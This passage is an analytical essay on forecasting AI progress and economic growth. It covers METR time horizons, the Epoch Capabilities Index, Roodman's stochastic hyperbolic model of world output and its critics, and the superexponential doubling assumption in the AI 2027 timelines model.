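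None of this overturns the exponential trend. The models do not use release dates, and Fithian and Nguyen call the exponential growth "entirely empirical", adding that "we do not challenge it here". They also found that METR's published horizons follow ability more closely than their own corrected horizons do. When they rescaled the abilities to match the logarithms of METR's horizons, the two were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. METR's straight line runs through the flat stretch, so its horizons behave like a measure of ability expressed in minutes. The flat stretch therefore probably did not cause the bend in METR's trend around 2024, because the same bend would appear in the abilities.

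The shape of f matters more for long-range forecasts. The longest tasks take humans only about 30 hours, and Fithian and Nguyen see no reason why f should stay nearly straight for longer ones. A forecast of a one-month horizon extends the trend to 167 hours, so it assumes that f keeps its shape over a range where nobody has measured it.

### A capability index without human time

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures ability without converting it to minutes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculates the index by combining scores from 41 benchmarks. Each benchmark is informative only for a while, because weak systems score near zero and strong ones near 100 per cent. The index links benchmarks through systems tested on several of them, so it covers a longer period than any single benchmark.

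Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. The predicted score of a system on a benchmark is

score = σ(α·(C − D))

where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones, and σ is the same logistic function as in METR's success curve. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. The equation does not fix the zero or the unit. Adding the same number to every C and D changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every α. The researchers had to fix both by convention, and Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

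In the original units, the best systems improved by about 0.55 a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67, and the trend was close to a straight line. Ho and colleagues then fitted a conversion to METR's horizons, using around 60 per cent of the systems METR had measured and keeping the rest for checking:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

The fit had an R² of 0.85. Under this formula, a gain of 0.55 on the index multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so linear progress on the index means the horizon doubles about every four months.

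Epoch AI describes its current index as linear and says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It says other quantities need not be linear in the index; for example, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon when Epoch launched the index. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, while non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. At 5 points per doubling, these rates imply that the horizon doubles every 4.3 months and every 10 months, respectively.

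### Lewis's objection to both axes

Charted over time, the index follows a gentle straight line, while time horizons in hours follow a steep upward curve. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that both charts show the same trend on different vertical scales. METR's success curve is σ(β·(log h − log t)), where the logarithm of the horizon h takes the place of capability C in the index's equation, so when C rises linearly, h rises exponentially. Lewis found the same pattern in METR's raw scores, where every extra 6 per cent of tasks completed corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

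He suggests that the exponential comes from people, because the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. Research on test-takers finds that completion times vary proportionally, as this would predict. A more able person is also faster by a roughly constant factor, and METR found that engineers who knew a codebase were about ten times faster than others on the same tasks. If he is right, steady progress in ability would make the horizon grow exponentially, however AI systems improved.

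Lewis also asks what would follow if capability were proportional to the horizon in minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has 719, so the 426-minute step between them would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Claude Opus 4.5. The same is true of any quantity that more than doubles, and Lewis takes this as a sign that minutes are the wrong unit for capability.

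Lewis also does not think the index has the right unit. The logistic function determines the size of each step. On a benchmark with α = 1, a rise from 27 to 50 per cent counts as one unit and a rise from 50 to 88 per cent as two, and a different function would give different step sizes. The choice of function matters little for the overall trend. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent, and it fitted about as well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic). Lewis objects more strongly to the assumption that every benchmark follows the same shape. Without it, the scores determine the order of the systems but not the distances between them. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier essay, makes a similar point about a single test: solving half the problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions, shows that a system is better than one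 that solves a third, but not by how much.

Lewis uses this to question the acceleration of 2024. Many newer benchmarks test multi-step reasoning, and he estimates that benchmarks published from 2024 onward separate systems about 1.5 times more sharply than older ones. METR's tasks are similarly divided between very short single actions and longer projects. If a project needs 20 steps in a row, raising the reliability of each step from 95 to 98 per cent raises the chance of finishing from 36 to 67 per cent. Steady progress would therefore look faster once systems moved from the short tasks to the long ones. The index and the time horizon could then be distorted in the same way, and their agreement would be weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems.

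The evidence for this explanation is weak, and Lewis himself calls it far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may be sharper, and if so, the model corrects for this. He also expects the speed-up to remain if the function is changed, and to shrink only slightly if the index used only benchmarks older than the systems they test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares the index with three other measures, including the logarithm of METR's horizon. By Lewis's account, two of the three also show the 2024 acceleration, and the exception is a single benchmark.

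### Replies to Lewis

Readers of the essay agreed with much of it, and one said that almost everyone who works on these measures agrees too. Another replied that the index and the horizon express the same thing in different units, so linear progress in one corresponds exactly to exponential improvement in the other.

The mathematics supports that reply. METR's success curve can be rearranged to give the odds of success, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

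odds = (h/t)^β

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model of games, in which each player has a strength and the odds that one beats another are the ratio of their strengths. The Elo rating used in chess is a logarithm of that strength. An exponential trend in the horizon therefore means that the odds of success on tasks of a given length grow by the same factor every year. With β at 0.86 and a horizon that doubles every 131 days, that factor is 5.3.

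Lewis accepts winning odds as a genuine scale for games, because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning at chess. He doubts that the odds of completing a test task measure general ability in the same way. Someone who is a thousand times more likely to win a coding contest is not obviously a thousand times better at coding.

Another reader compared the problem with temperature. Thermometers based on different materials give different readings except at the points where their makers calibrate them to match, and even the Kelvin scale does not determine whether a step from 10 to 100 degrees is as large as one from 100 to 1,000. Scientists still use temperature because it predicts outcomes they care about. On this view, a scale for AI would be justified if it did the same. Lewis leaves the possibility open but notes that AI has few fixed points comparable to freezing and boiling.

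He regards economic measures as the least bad alternative, since money has a natural unit and people care about it directly. But a forecaster still can't tell from the unit how long a trend will last. A commenter who liked the idea pointed out that, on the current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

### What "exponential" can mean

The shape of a growth curve depends on the scale used to measure progress. Suppose that METR's horizon doubles every 131 days with β at 0.86, and that a system now has a 20 per cent chance of success on tasks of some length. One, two and three years later, the chance at that length is about 57, 87 and 97 per cent. The same progress is exponential in the horizon, a straight line in the logarithm of the odds, and S-shaped in the success rate, so a forecaster could correctly describe it as explosive, steady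 or levelling off, depending on the scale.

"AI progress is exponential" means little more than "AI is improving" unless it specifies a quantity. Later data can contradict a more specific claim, such as "the length of software tasks that AI systems complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every four months since 2023". "Accelerating" has the same problem, because a trend that curves upward when plotted in hours may be straight on a logarithmic scale and curve again on another scale.

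A forecast date changes when the forecaster fits a new straight line on a logarithmic axis, but not when the same curve is only replotted there. For example, a straight line in hours through the measurements for Claude Opus 4.5 (4.9 hours, November 2025) and Claude Mythos Preview (17.4 hours, April 2026) reaches a one-month horizon of 167 hours in August 2030. A straight line through the logarithms of the same two measurements reaches it in December 2026.

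## Stochastic hyperbolic models of world economic output

Forecasters have a far longer data series for world economic output than for any measure of AI, with rough estimates going back 12,000 years. Output is also measured in money, which avoids most of the difficulty of choosing a scale for ability. By these estimates, output doubled about once every 1,800 years in the ten millennia before year 1, and it doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019. Several authors have modeled this history as hyperbolic growth and extrapolated it.

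### Hyperbolic fits to population

The first hyperbolic fits used population data. Von Foerster's 1960 paper, which gave the joke date for infinite population, also gave a reason for the curve. If two separate populations each grow by 1 per cent a year, their total also grows by 1 per cent, which means exponential growth requires no contact between people. But people compete for land and food, which slows growth, and copy one another's inventions, which speeds it up. If copying has the stronger effect, a larger population grows at a faster rate.

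Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, suggests that von Foerster and his colleagues, working in the age of the slide rule, probably chose the singularity date first by some informal method. With that date fixed, the hyperbola becomes a straight line in logarithms, so they could estimate the remaining parameters by ordinary least squares.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer extended the population series to a million years and proposed an economic mechanism for its growth. In his model, more people have more ideas, so technology improves faster. Better technology feeds more people, and the population grows until income per person is back at subsistence. Population therefore rises in step with technology, and its growth rate rises with its size. Kremer tested this by regressing the growth rate between successive observations on the population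 at the start of each interval. With data up to 1960, he estimated the exponent b in the growth law at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11.

### Twelve thousand years of output

Roodman applied the same law to gross world product (GWP), the world's total annual output, because he considers output a better guide than population to the capacity to innovate. He preferred to start in 10,000 BCE because earlier figures are even more conjectural and the period before language may have followed different rules.

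The first value in his series, $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, is four million people multiplied by $400 each, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Population up to 1400 comes from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Maddison estimated income per person for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and later dates. For the gaps before 1500, Roodman assumed that income moved in step with population. Output comes to $78 billion in year 1, $274 billion in 1500, $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019.

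A database of historical land use gives the uncertainty in population as ±100 per cent for 10,000 BCE, ±75 per cent for year 1, ±25 per cent for 1700 and ±1 per cent for 2000. He used these figures as weights, so the oldest observations count a third as much as the newest.

### Why a smooth curve is the wrong model

The simplest way to fit a hyperbola is to treat each observation as a point on a smooth curve plus an independent error. This suits measurement errors but not real shocks such as plagues. A plague shrinks the economy, and under hyperbolic growth a smaller economy also grows at a lower rate, so the effect can last for centuries. In the model Roodman eventually fitted, a shock that cuts output by 10 per cent in 10,000 BCE delays the singularity by more than 700 years, while the same shock in 2019 delays it by less than two years.

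He argues more generally, in a reply posted under Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, that any curve fits any series if the errors can take any form. If someone fits an S-curve that goes flat in 1950 to a population that kept growing, the errors after 1950 are all positive, which shows that the curve has the wrong shape. A forecaster therefore has to say how the errors should behave and check that they do.

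Kremer checked his errors, and his method predicts each observation from the one before, so it lets shocks carry forward. But it treats intervals of different lengths inconsistently. Suppose the regression is correct for five-year steps. A positive shock in the first step raises both the starting point and the expected growth of the second, so the shocks interact over ten years. The same regression applied directly to a ten-year interval has a single error term and no such interaction, so it cannot be correct for both interval lengths, and Kremer's data contain many different ones. Roodman compared this method with his own on simulated histories in which he knew the true exponent. The estimates from Kremer's method had a standard deviation of 0.136, compared with 0.05 for Roodman's.

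### The stochastic equation

A stochastic differential equation solves the problem of unequal intervals, because it adds a random shock at every instant and works out what those shocks amount to over any length of time. Roodman's equation is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Here Y is GWP and dY is its change over a very short time dt. The term s·Y^(1+B) matches the right side of the growth law dx/dt = a·x^(1+b), with s in place of a and B in place of b. It represents output that society reinvests in its productive capacity. The term δ·Y is a constant percentage gain or loss, and a negative δ means depreciation, as when tools wear out or people forget skills.

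The last term adds randomness. dW is a random step with mean zero and variance dt, independent of everything that came before, and σ sets the size of the shocks. The square root is the geometric mean of the quantities in the two growth terms. As a percentage of output, the shocks are therefore proportional to Y^(B/2), so they are larger in a larger economy.

He chose this form of randomness because it makes the equation solvable. The solution uses the variable X = Y^(−B), where Y is output. Without shocks or depreciation, X falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the date when Y becomes infinite. With shocks and depreciation, X follows a random process that the mathematician William Feller solved in 1951 and that financial economists also use. Output becomes infinite if this process reaches zero.

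Feller's solution gives the probability of every possible GWP at a later date, given GWP now. To estimate the four parameters, Roodman computes how probable each observation is given the previous one, and picks the values that make the whole series most probable. The same equation applies whether observations are 5,000 years apart or nine.

### An explosion in about 2047

His preferred fit uses 35 intervals, with observations every ten years after 1950. It gives B = 0.55 (standard error 0.05), so growth is faster than exponential but accelerates less sharply than in Kremer's population model. The estimate of δ is slightly negative but indistinguishable from zero. Setting s to zero, which means constant average growth throughout history, makes the fit far worse.

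At the 2019 level of output, s·Y^B is about 7 per cent a year. The growth law's formula for the time left until output becomes infinite, 1/(B × growth rate), gives 25 years. Random shocks lengthen the median wait to 28 years, which puts the median date at 2047, because a fall in output delays the explosion by more than an equal rise brings it forward. The 95 per cent confidence range for that median is 16 years either way. Even with the parameters fixed at their best estimates, shocks spread the possible explosion dates, with 90 per cent of the probability between 2039 and 2059.

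In Roodman's fitted model, the probability that output never explodes is about 10^−69. Depreciation outweighs reinvestment only if gross world product is below about $70 million, so random shocks would have to shrink the world economy roughly a millionfold to prevent the explosion. This probability is valid only if the model's equation is right. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible without making it inevitable, but the fitted model still makes it almost certain.

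Simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE show how much the shocks matter over long periods. The median history explodes in 1527. In a set of 20, one explodes by 3000 BCE, and others have not exploded by 5000 CE.

The date of the explosion also depends on the data. The table collects the alternative fits that Roodman reports.

| Data | B | Median explosion date |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
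| The same, with yearly data after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred, with old values lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred, with old values raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Brad De Long's GWP estimates, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

In the two rows with altered old values, the earliest figure is multiplied or divided by 2.7 and recent figures change by about 1 per cent. Even errors that large move the date by only a few years, because the time left depends mostly on current output. The choice between yearly and ten-yearly data matters more. Yearly data include booms and recessions that soon reverse, and these lead the equation to underestimate the tendency to accelerate.

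The last two rows are the most damaging to the forecast. A forecaster using the preferred series in 2000 would have predicted the explosion for 2031, but nineteen more years of data delayed the predicted date by sixteen years, to 2047. The forecast from De Long's series has already failed.

When Roodman fits the model to data that begin a million years ago, with yearly data after 1950, it implies a 98 per cent chance that a human economy starting from the first value never takes off. He suggests that either humanity was lucky, and only lucky civilisations get to study their own growth, or the model leaves out something substantial. He says the second is surely true in any case.

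### Growth since 1820

Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. The fit looks worse when each period is examined separately. The next table compares average growth in his series with the expected growth rate in his preferred equation, s·Y^B + δ, evaluated at the middle of each period on a logarithmic scale. Both are continuous rates.

| Period | Growth in the data, per year | Growth in the fitted equation, per year |
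|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE – 1 CE | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| 1 – 1500 | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| 1500 – 1820 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 1820 – 1913 | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 1913 – 1950 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 1950 – 1973 | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| 1973 – 2000 | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| 2000 – 2019 | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Growth was slower than the equation implies before the industrial revolution, faster from 1820 until the 1970s, and slower again since then.

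To measure how unusual each period was, Roodman refitted the model using only the data before each date, simulated forward, and found the percentile of the actual value among the simulated ones. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. All four values since 1990 were at low percentiles. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly and independent of one another. A test on the preferred fit rejects independence (p = 0.007).

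No single recent decade is very improbable under the model, however. With the fitted values, the median forecast from 2010 for 2019 is about $94 trillion, which puts actual output of $73.6 trillion at roughly the 23rd percentile. The percentile is not lower because the model implies very large shocks. At the current size of the economy, their standard deviation is about 10 per cent of output a year, yet annual growth from 1951 to 2019 always lay between −0.7 and 7.3 per cent. Roodman warns that his equation may misjudge the randomness in history, because the exponent B governs both the acceleration and the shocks. If recent shocks are much smaller than the model implies, the slowdown is stronger evidence against it than the 23rd percentile suggests.

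The pattern has continued since the paper. Starting from 2019, the model's median forecast for world output in 2026 is about $123 trillion, which would require growth of 7.6 per cent a year. At the 2.9 per cent recorded in 2019, output would be about $90 trillion. World output fell in 2020 during the pandemic, and its actual path has been much closer to the lower projection.

### An economy in which technology feeds on output

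A single equation for GWP leaves out the reason growth should accelerate. Roodman therefore also studied a model, without random shocks, in which five inputs produce output:

Y = A · K^0.3 · P^0.3 · H^0.3 · R^0.1

A is technology, K is capital, P is population, H is skills and R is natural resources, which he at first holds fixed. Each input F changes according to

dF/dt = s_F · A^(φ_F) · Y + δ_F · F

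The share s_F of output goes into producing more of F, and δ_F is usually the rate at which F wears out. The exponent φ_F describes how better technology changes the return on that spending. For technology itself he uses φ = −0.5, so ideas get harder to find as technology improves. When technology has quadrupled, a dollar of research adds half as much to it as before.

This economy has no lasting steady state. In one simulation, technology, capital and skills start at 0.03117 and population at 1. The economy stays nearly still for thousands of years, then explodes in about 1800. If the first three values start 0.3 per cent lower, it decays forever. The model's algebra shows that if output feeds every input, constant positive growth is in general impossible.

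Standard growth theory avoids this result by assumption. Robert Solow's 1950s model, which economists still teach, assumes that technology and labour grow at fixed rates set outside the model, so the economy ends up growing steadily. But richer societies spend more on research. When Roodman lets output contribute to technology and labour, as it already does to capital, the standard equations produce accelerating growth. The hyperbola therefore has a basis in growth theory as well as fitting the data.

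It can also survive quite strong difficulty in finding ideas. The feedback is explosive if the following sum, taken over all the inputs that output feeds, is greater than one:

sum of α_F · (1 + φ_F/(1 − φ))

Here α_F is the input's exponent in the production equation and φ is the value for technology. With his illustrative numbers, the sum is 1.57, and it stays above one for any φ above −9. He estimated a φ of about −3 from US data for 1930 to 2015 by adapting a well-known study of falling research productivity. Growth can still accelerate while research becomes much less productive per dollar, because an accelerating economy has more dollars to spend on research.

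### From explosion to collapse

A small change to the treatment of natural resources reverses the outcome. Roodman lets resources renew themselves by 0.1 per cent a year and lets economic activity use them up at a rate of 1 per cent of output:

dR/dt = 0.001·R − 0.01·Y

While output is less than a tenth of the resource stock, the stock grows, and with the extra resources the explosion happens about a thousand years earlier. Once output takes off, depletion exceeds renewal. The loss barely affects production at first, because with an exponent of 0.1, halving the resource stock lowers output by only 7 per cent. The economy therefore keeps growing and depleting the stock. When the stock approaches zero, output collapses too, because production multiplies the inputs together.

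He does not offer this as a forecast. People in the simulation never react to scarcity, whereas real people might switch to cleaner energy or repair the damage. But the simulation shows that output need not become infinite in an accelerating economy, so the infinite output in simpler versions is no reason to reject every accelerating model.

Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that growth is unstable. Output cannot become infinite, because innovations take time to spread and the sun supplies a limited flow of energy. But a system whose growth rate rises with its size tends to move away from any steady path, either up or down. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another upward break, and lists climate change, nuclear winter, engineered pandemics and AI itself among possible causes of a downward one. On this reading, the model is useful because it allows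 for a wider range of futures than a conventional forecast of 2.5 per cent growth or less, and the predicted date of 2047 matters little.

This is a reasonable defence of taking extreme growth seriously, but a forecaster who accepts it gives up the model's precision and so cannot also use 2047 as a median date for transformative AI.

### How much the ancient figures can support

The case for a long-running hyperbola depends on growth having accelerated before the industrial revolution. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found very little evidence that it did. He traced Kremer's population estimates for the years between 10,000 and 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The archaeological datasets he examined, some of which use radiocarbon dates to track population, mostly showed no clear hyperbolic pattern, and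 the best-grounded ones were weakly in tension with one. He concluded that growth rates certainly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but that a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a hyperbola does.

The earlier acceleration in Roodman's series depends heavily on the estimate of output in year 1. Output grew by 0.04 per cent a year before year 1 and by 0.08 per cent a year from then until 1500. If output in year 1 was 75 per cent higher, the upper end of the uncertainty range for population at that date, the two rates are almost identical, at about 0.045 per cent. His sensitivity tests don't capture this because they raise or lower all the ancient values together, which leaves much of the relation between them intact.

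The most detailed reply came from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, in the discussion under Garfinkel's essay. He accepted that the figures for year 1 to 1500 were too noisy to show acceleration, but thought they made up only about a third of the relevant evidence. Growth was faster in the long period after 10,000 BCE than before it, and it accelerated clearly after 1500, when the data are best. He also distrusted the radiocarbon evidence, because when people change how they live, they also change what they leave behind to be dated.

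Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong claim. Garfinkel defined hyperbolic growth as a growth rate proportional to output, which means B = 1. A singularity needs only B above zero, and the estimate for GWP is 0.55. A smaller B implies slower acceleration, which is harder to detect in noisy data, so Garfinkel's evidence against B = 1 does not rule out a smaller positive B. The data are also too noisy to confirm one.

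Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, part of a series arguing that this may be the most important century, calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems about right for the period since 1500. Data for earlier periods fit a hyperbola mainly because they fit almost any growth curve.

### A few separate accelerations

The main rival to the hyperbola is older than Roodman's model. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson modelled two million years of output as a sum of exponentials:

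Y = c₁·e^(g₁·t) + c₂·e^(g₂·t) + c₃·e^(g₃·t)

Each term, or growth mode, has its own constant growth rate g and starting size c. The modes correspond roughly to hunting, farming and industry. All are present from the beginning, but a fast mode that starts tiny takes a long time to become visible.

A two-sector example shows how this differs from a hyperbola. Suppose an economy of size 1,000 grows by 0.1 per cent a year and contains a sector of size 1 that grows by 3 per cent. Total growth is 0.10 per cent at the start, 0.15 per cent after a century, 0.8 per cent after two, 2.6 per cent after three and 3.0 per cent after four. During the second and third centuries, growth accelerates as if the economy were heading for a singularity. It then levels off at 3 per cent because the fast sector makes up nearly all of the economy. Under this account, growth has been steady since the mid-twentieth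 century because the transition to the fast sector is complete.

Hanson extrapolated from past transitions and suggested that the next one would still bring an economy that doubles in days or weeks. If a further transition followed in the same pattern, it would come within days, as Roodman points out, and a series of modes would approach a singularity much as a hyperbola does. The date of the next transition is even less certain than the date of a hyperbola's explosion, because the forecast depends on a pattern in the spacing of two or three events.

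Christiano preferred the hyperbola because it has fewer parameters. He argued that three exponentials with freely chosen switching dates can imitate almost any noisy series, and that they fit the data after 1500 badly. Garfinkel saw separate breaks in the archaeological data, but Christiano noted that the breaks fell at different events in different datasets, as they would if people were fitting trends to noise. Another participant gave more weight to history than to the number of parameters. He could describe specific events that would cause a sudden change, such as the adoption of farming, and found the story behind continuous acceleration much vaguer.

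Garfinkel did not settle on Hanson's model. He thought growth before the modern era was most likely too messy for any simple curve to describe, with a rough upper limit that differed from one era to the next. Roodman also came to find episodes of acceleration quite plausible, and gave significant weight to the possibility that they have all ended. He objected that nobody had written down a simple equation that produces them, so nobody could test the idea as strictly as he had tested his own.

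The two accounts can overlap in the case of AI. Christiano's example is an automated part of the economy that doubles every one to two years. When it makes up 10 per cent of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds 10. The effect on world output would then be small until shortly before it became very large, and a curve fitted to past GWP would not predict it.

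### Falling birth rates and the return of the feedback

Another explanation of the recent slowdown is that growth was hyperbolic for most of history, but the cause of that pattern has stopped working. Slate Star Codex's *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) plots the time the world economy took to double against the date. Under hyperbolic growth, this doubling time falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. For most of history, the points lie close to a line that reaches zero in the early twenty-first century, but they then depart from it. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth over the past half-century has lagged far behind the long-run acceleration.

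In Kremer's mechanism, more ideas produce more output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. The link from output to people may have broken, because richer societies have had fewer children since the mid-twentieth century. Roodman reports that births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. When he fits his equation to population instead of GWP, the median explosion date moves to 2175.

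His condition for explosive growth shows how much this link matters. The table gives the feedback sum for two values of φ, using his illustrative exponents. The second column of figures assumes that output no longer affects population, and the third assumes that the stock of skills also depends on the number of people.

| Difficulty of finding ideas | Output feeds all inputs | Population independent | Population and skills independent |
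|---|---|---|---|
| φ = −0.5 | 1.57 | 1.29 | 0.97 |
| φ = −3 | 1.15 | 0.86 | 0.55 |

With φ = −3, the estimate from US data, removing the population link is enough to bring the sum below one. The economy then settles into steady growth at a rate that depends on population growth. If population grows by 1 per cent a year, output grows by 2.1 per cent, and if population stops growing, output eventually does too. With φ = −0.5, growth can still explode without the population link, but not if skills are also limited.

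US data fit this account imperfectly. Population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while growth in output per person stayed close to 1.7 per cent throughout. If the number of people determined how quickly new ideas appeared, growth per person should have slowed, unless a rising share of people in research or ideas from abroad compensated. Roodman treats the steadiness of modern growth as the real puzzle, since theory explains acceleration more easily.

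AI could restore the link, because computers are an input that the economy can buy with its output. A reader of *1960* argued that people have found another way to replicate themselves, through machines, and that AI with human-level research ability would return growth to the hyperbolic path. In the table, AI systems that could do all human work would move the economy from the right-hand column back to the left.

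Partial automation may not be enough to push the feedback sum past one. Population and skills together have an exponent of 0.6 in the production equation, so if AI supplies a fraction f of that labour, the sum rises by 0.6·f. It passes one when AI supplies about 6 per cent of labour if φ = −0.5, and 75 per cent if φ = −3. The equation lets machines and people substitute for each other fairly easily. If some essential tasks stay with people, they could hold back growth even after AI takes over most of the others. The acceleration would also need energy, materials and chip factories, which take time to expand.

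The argument for explosive growth from AI therefore depends on how much labour AI can replace and how hard new ideas are to find, and a hyperbola fitted to 12,000 years of GWP measures neither. The long-run estimate of B implies a φ of about 0.2, which would make the feedback strong, but the US estimate of φ, −3, comes from the period most like the present.

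## Shrinking doubling times in the AI 2027 timelines model

Roodman estimated the curvature of his hyperbola from 12,000 years of economic data. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, extended METR's six-year series of time horizons with a hyperbola whose curvature it chose by judgement. It did this for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during that year. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the curve by saying that each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, but does not call it a hyperbola or give an equation.

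### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

The AI 2027 timelines model forecasts when the first superhuman coder will arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. With 5 per cent of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, each finishing tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer.

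The simpler of the forecast's two methods extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for such a system. The other starts from a research engineering benchmark and uses the same curve in only one step. The table gives the inputs to the simpler method, with 80 per cent probability ranges.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon (80% success) | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
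| Required horizon | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| First doubling | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that doublings stay equally long | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each takes 10% less time | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that each takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |

*Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, an earlier version of the forecast, uses the same 10 per cent rule and shares.

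All durations are in working time, at 2,000 hours a year, so Lifland's requirement is 20,000 hours and Jurkovic's is 250 hours. The starting horizon is METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first doubling time is a compromise between the seven months METR found for 2019–2025, the three and a half months it found from 2024 onward, and two and a half months on SWE-bench Verified.

The required horizons differ by a factor of 80. Lifland thinks a superhuman coder must handle projects that take the best engineers about six months. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale because METR times its tasks differently. The argument for a shorter requirement is that METR's human participants had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI systems might outperform people at much of the work long before their horizons reach years.

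Each simulation randomly draws a required horizon, a first doubling time and one of the three growth patterns, then adds up the time the doublings take. The model also allows for the cost and speed of the AI system, the lead of companies' internal systems over public ones, and the help AI gives to AI research.

### Adding up the doublings

Let D be the length of the first doubling and r the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. The first n doublings take

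D + D·r + D·r² + … + D·r^(n−1) = D·(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

If r is below one, rⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total never exceeds D/(1 − r). With a first doubling of 4 months and a ratio of 0.9, the doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24, 2.92 months and so on, and infinitely many of them take 4/0.1 = 40 months in total.

The next table applies this to a system with a five-hour horizon, close to the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5.

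| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (1 month) | 5.1 | 20 months | 16.5 months |
| 2,000 hours (1 year) | 8.6 | 35 months | 24 months |
| 20,000 hours (10 years) | 12.0 | 48 months | 29 months |
| 250,000 hours (125 years) | 15.6 | 62 months | 32 months |
| Infinite | Infinite | Never | 40 months |

The curves are less than four months apart at a one-month horizon and 30 months apart at a 125-year horizon, so the growth pattern affects the forecast mainly when the target horizon is long.

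In the AI 2027 model, the horizon has to grow from 15 minutes, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The following times use the median inputs and leave out the model's other adjustments.

| | Jurkovic: 250 hours | Lifland: 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed | 10.0 | 16.3 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months |
| Constant doubling time | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 71 months | 168 months |

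The choice of growth pattern changes the forecast date by up to 11 years under Lifland's horizon requirement and by three and a half years under Jurkovic's. If doubling times shrink, the 80-fold disagreement about the required horizon changes the date by only eight months.

The forecast also depends on how much each doubling time shrinks. If each doubling were 15 per cent shorter than the last, Lifland's requirement would take 28 months to reach, and if each were 5 per cent shorter, it would take 51 months. The original model used exactly 10 per cent in every superexponential simulation.

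### Why the rule gives a hyperbola

The 10 per cent rule gives the same curve as the growth law dx/dt = a·x^(1+b). A horizon that starts at h₀ reaches h after n = log₂(h/h₀) doublings. If b = −log₂ r, then rⁿ = (h/h₀)^(−b). Substituting this into the sum, and writing T for the limit D/(1 − r), gives the time t at which the horizon reaches h:

t = T·(1 − (h/h₀)^(−b))

Solving for h:

h = h₀·(1 − t/T)^(−1/b)

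This is the hyperbola from the first section, which becomes infinite at time T. For r = 0.9, b is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.152, and the horizon grows as 1/(1 − t/T)^6.6. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, T is 45 months, so a curve that starts in April 2025 becomes infinite around the beginning of 2029. The range for the first doubling is 2.5 to 9 months, which gives a T of 25 to 90 months.

The curve is gentle compared with the other hyperbolas in this field. With Roodman's B of 0.55 for world output, each doubling takes about 32 per cent less time than the one before. With the q = 3 curve in the LessWrong dispute, each takes 21 per cent less.

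If each doubling takes 10 per cent longer than the last, the same law applies with b at about −0.14. The horizon then grows roughly as time to the power 7.3 and never becomes infinite.

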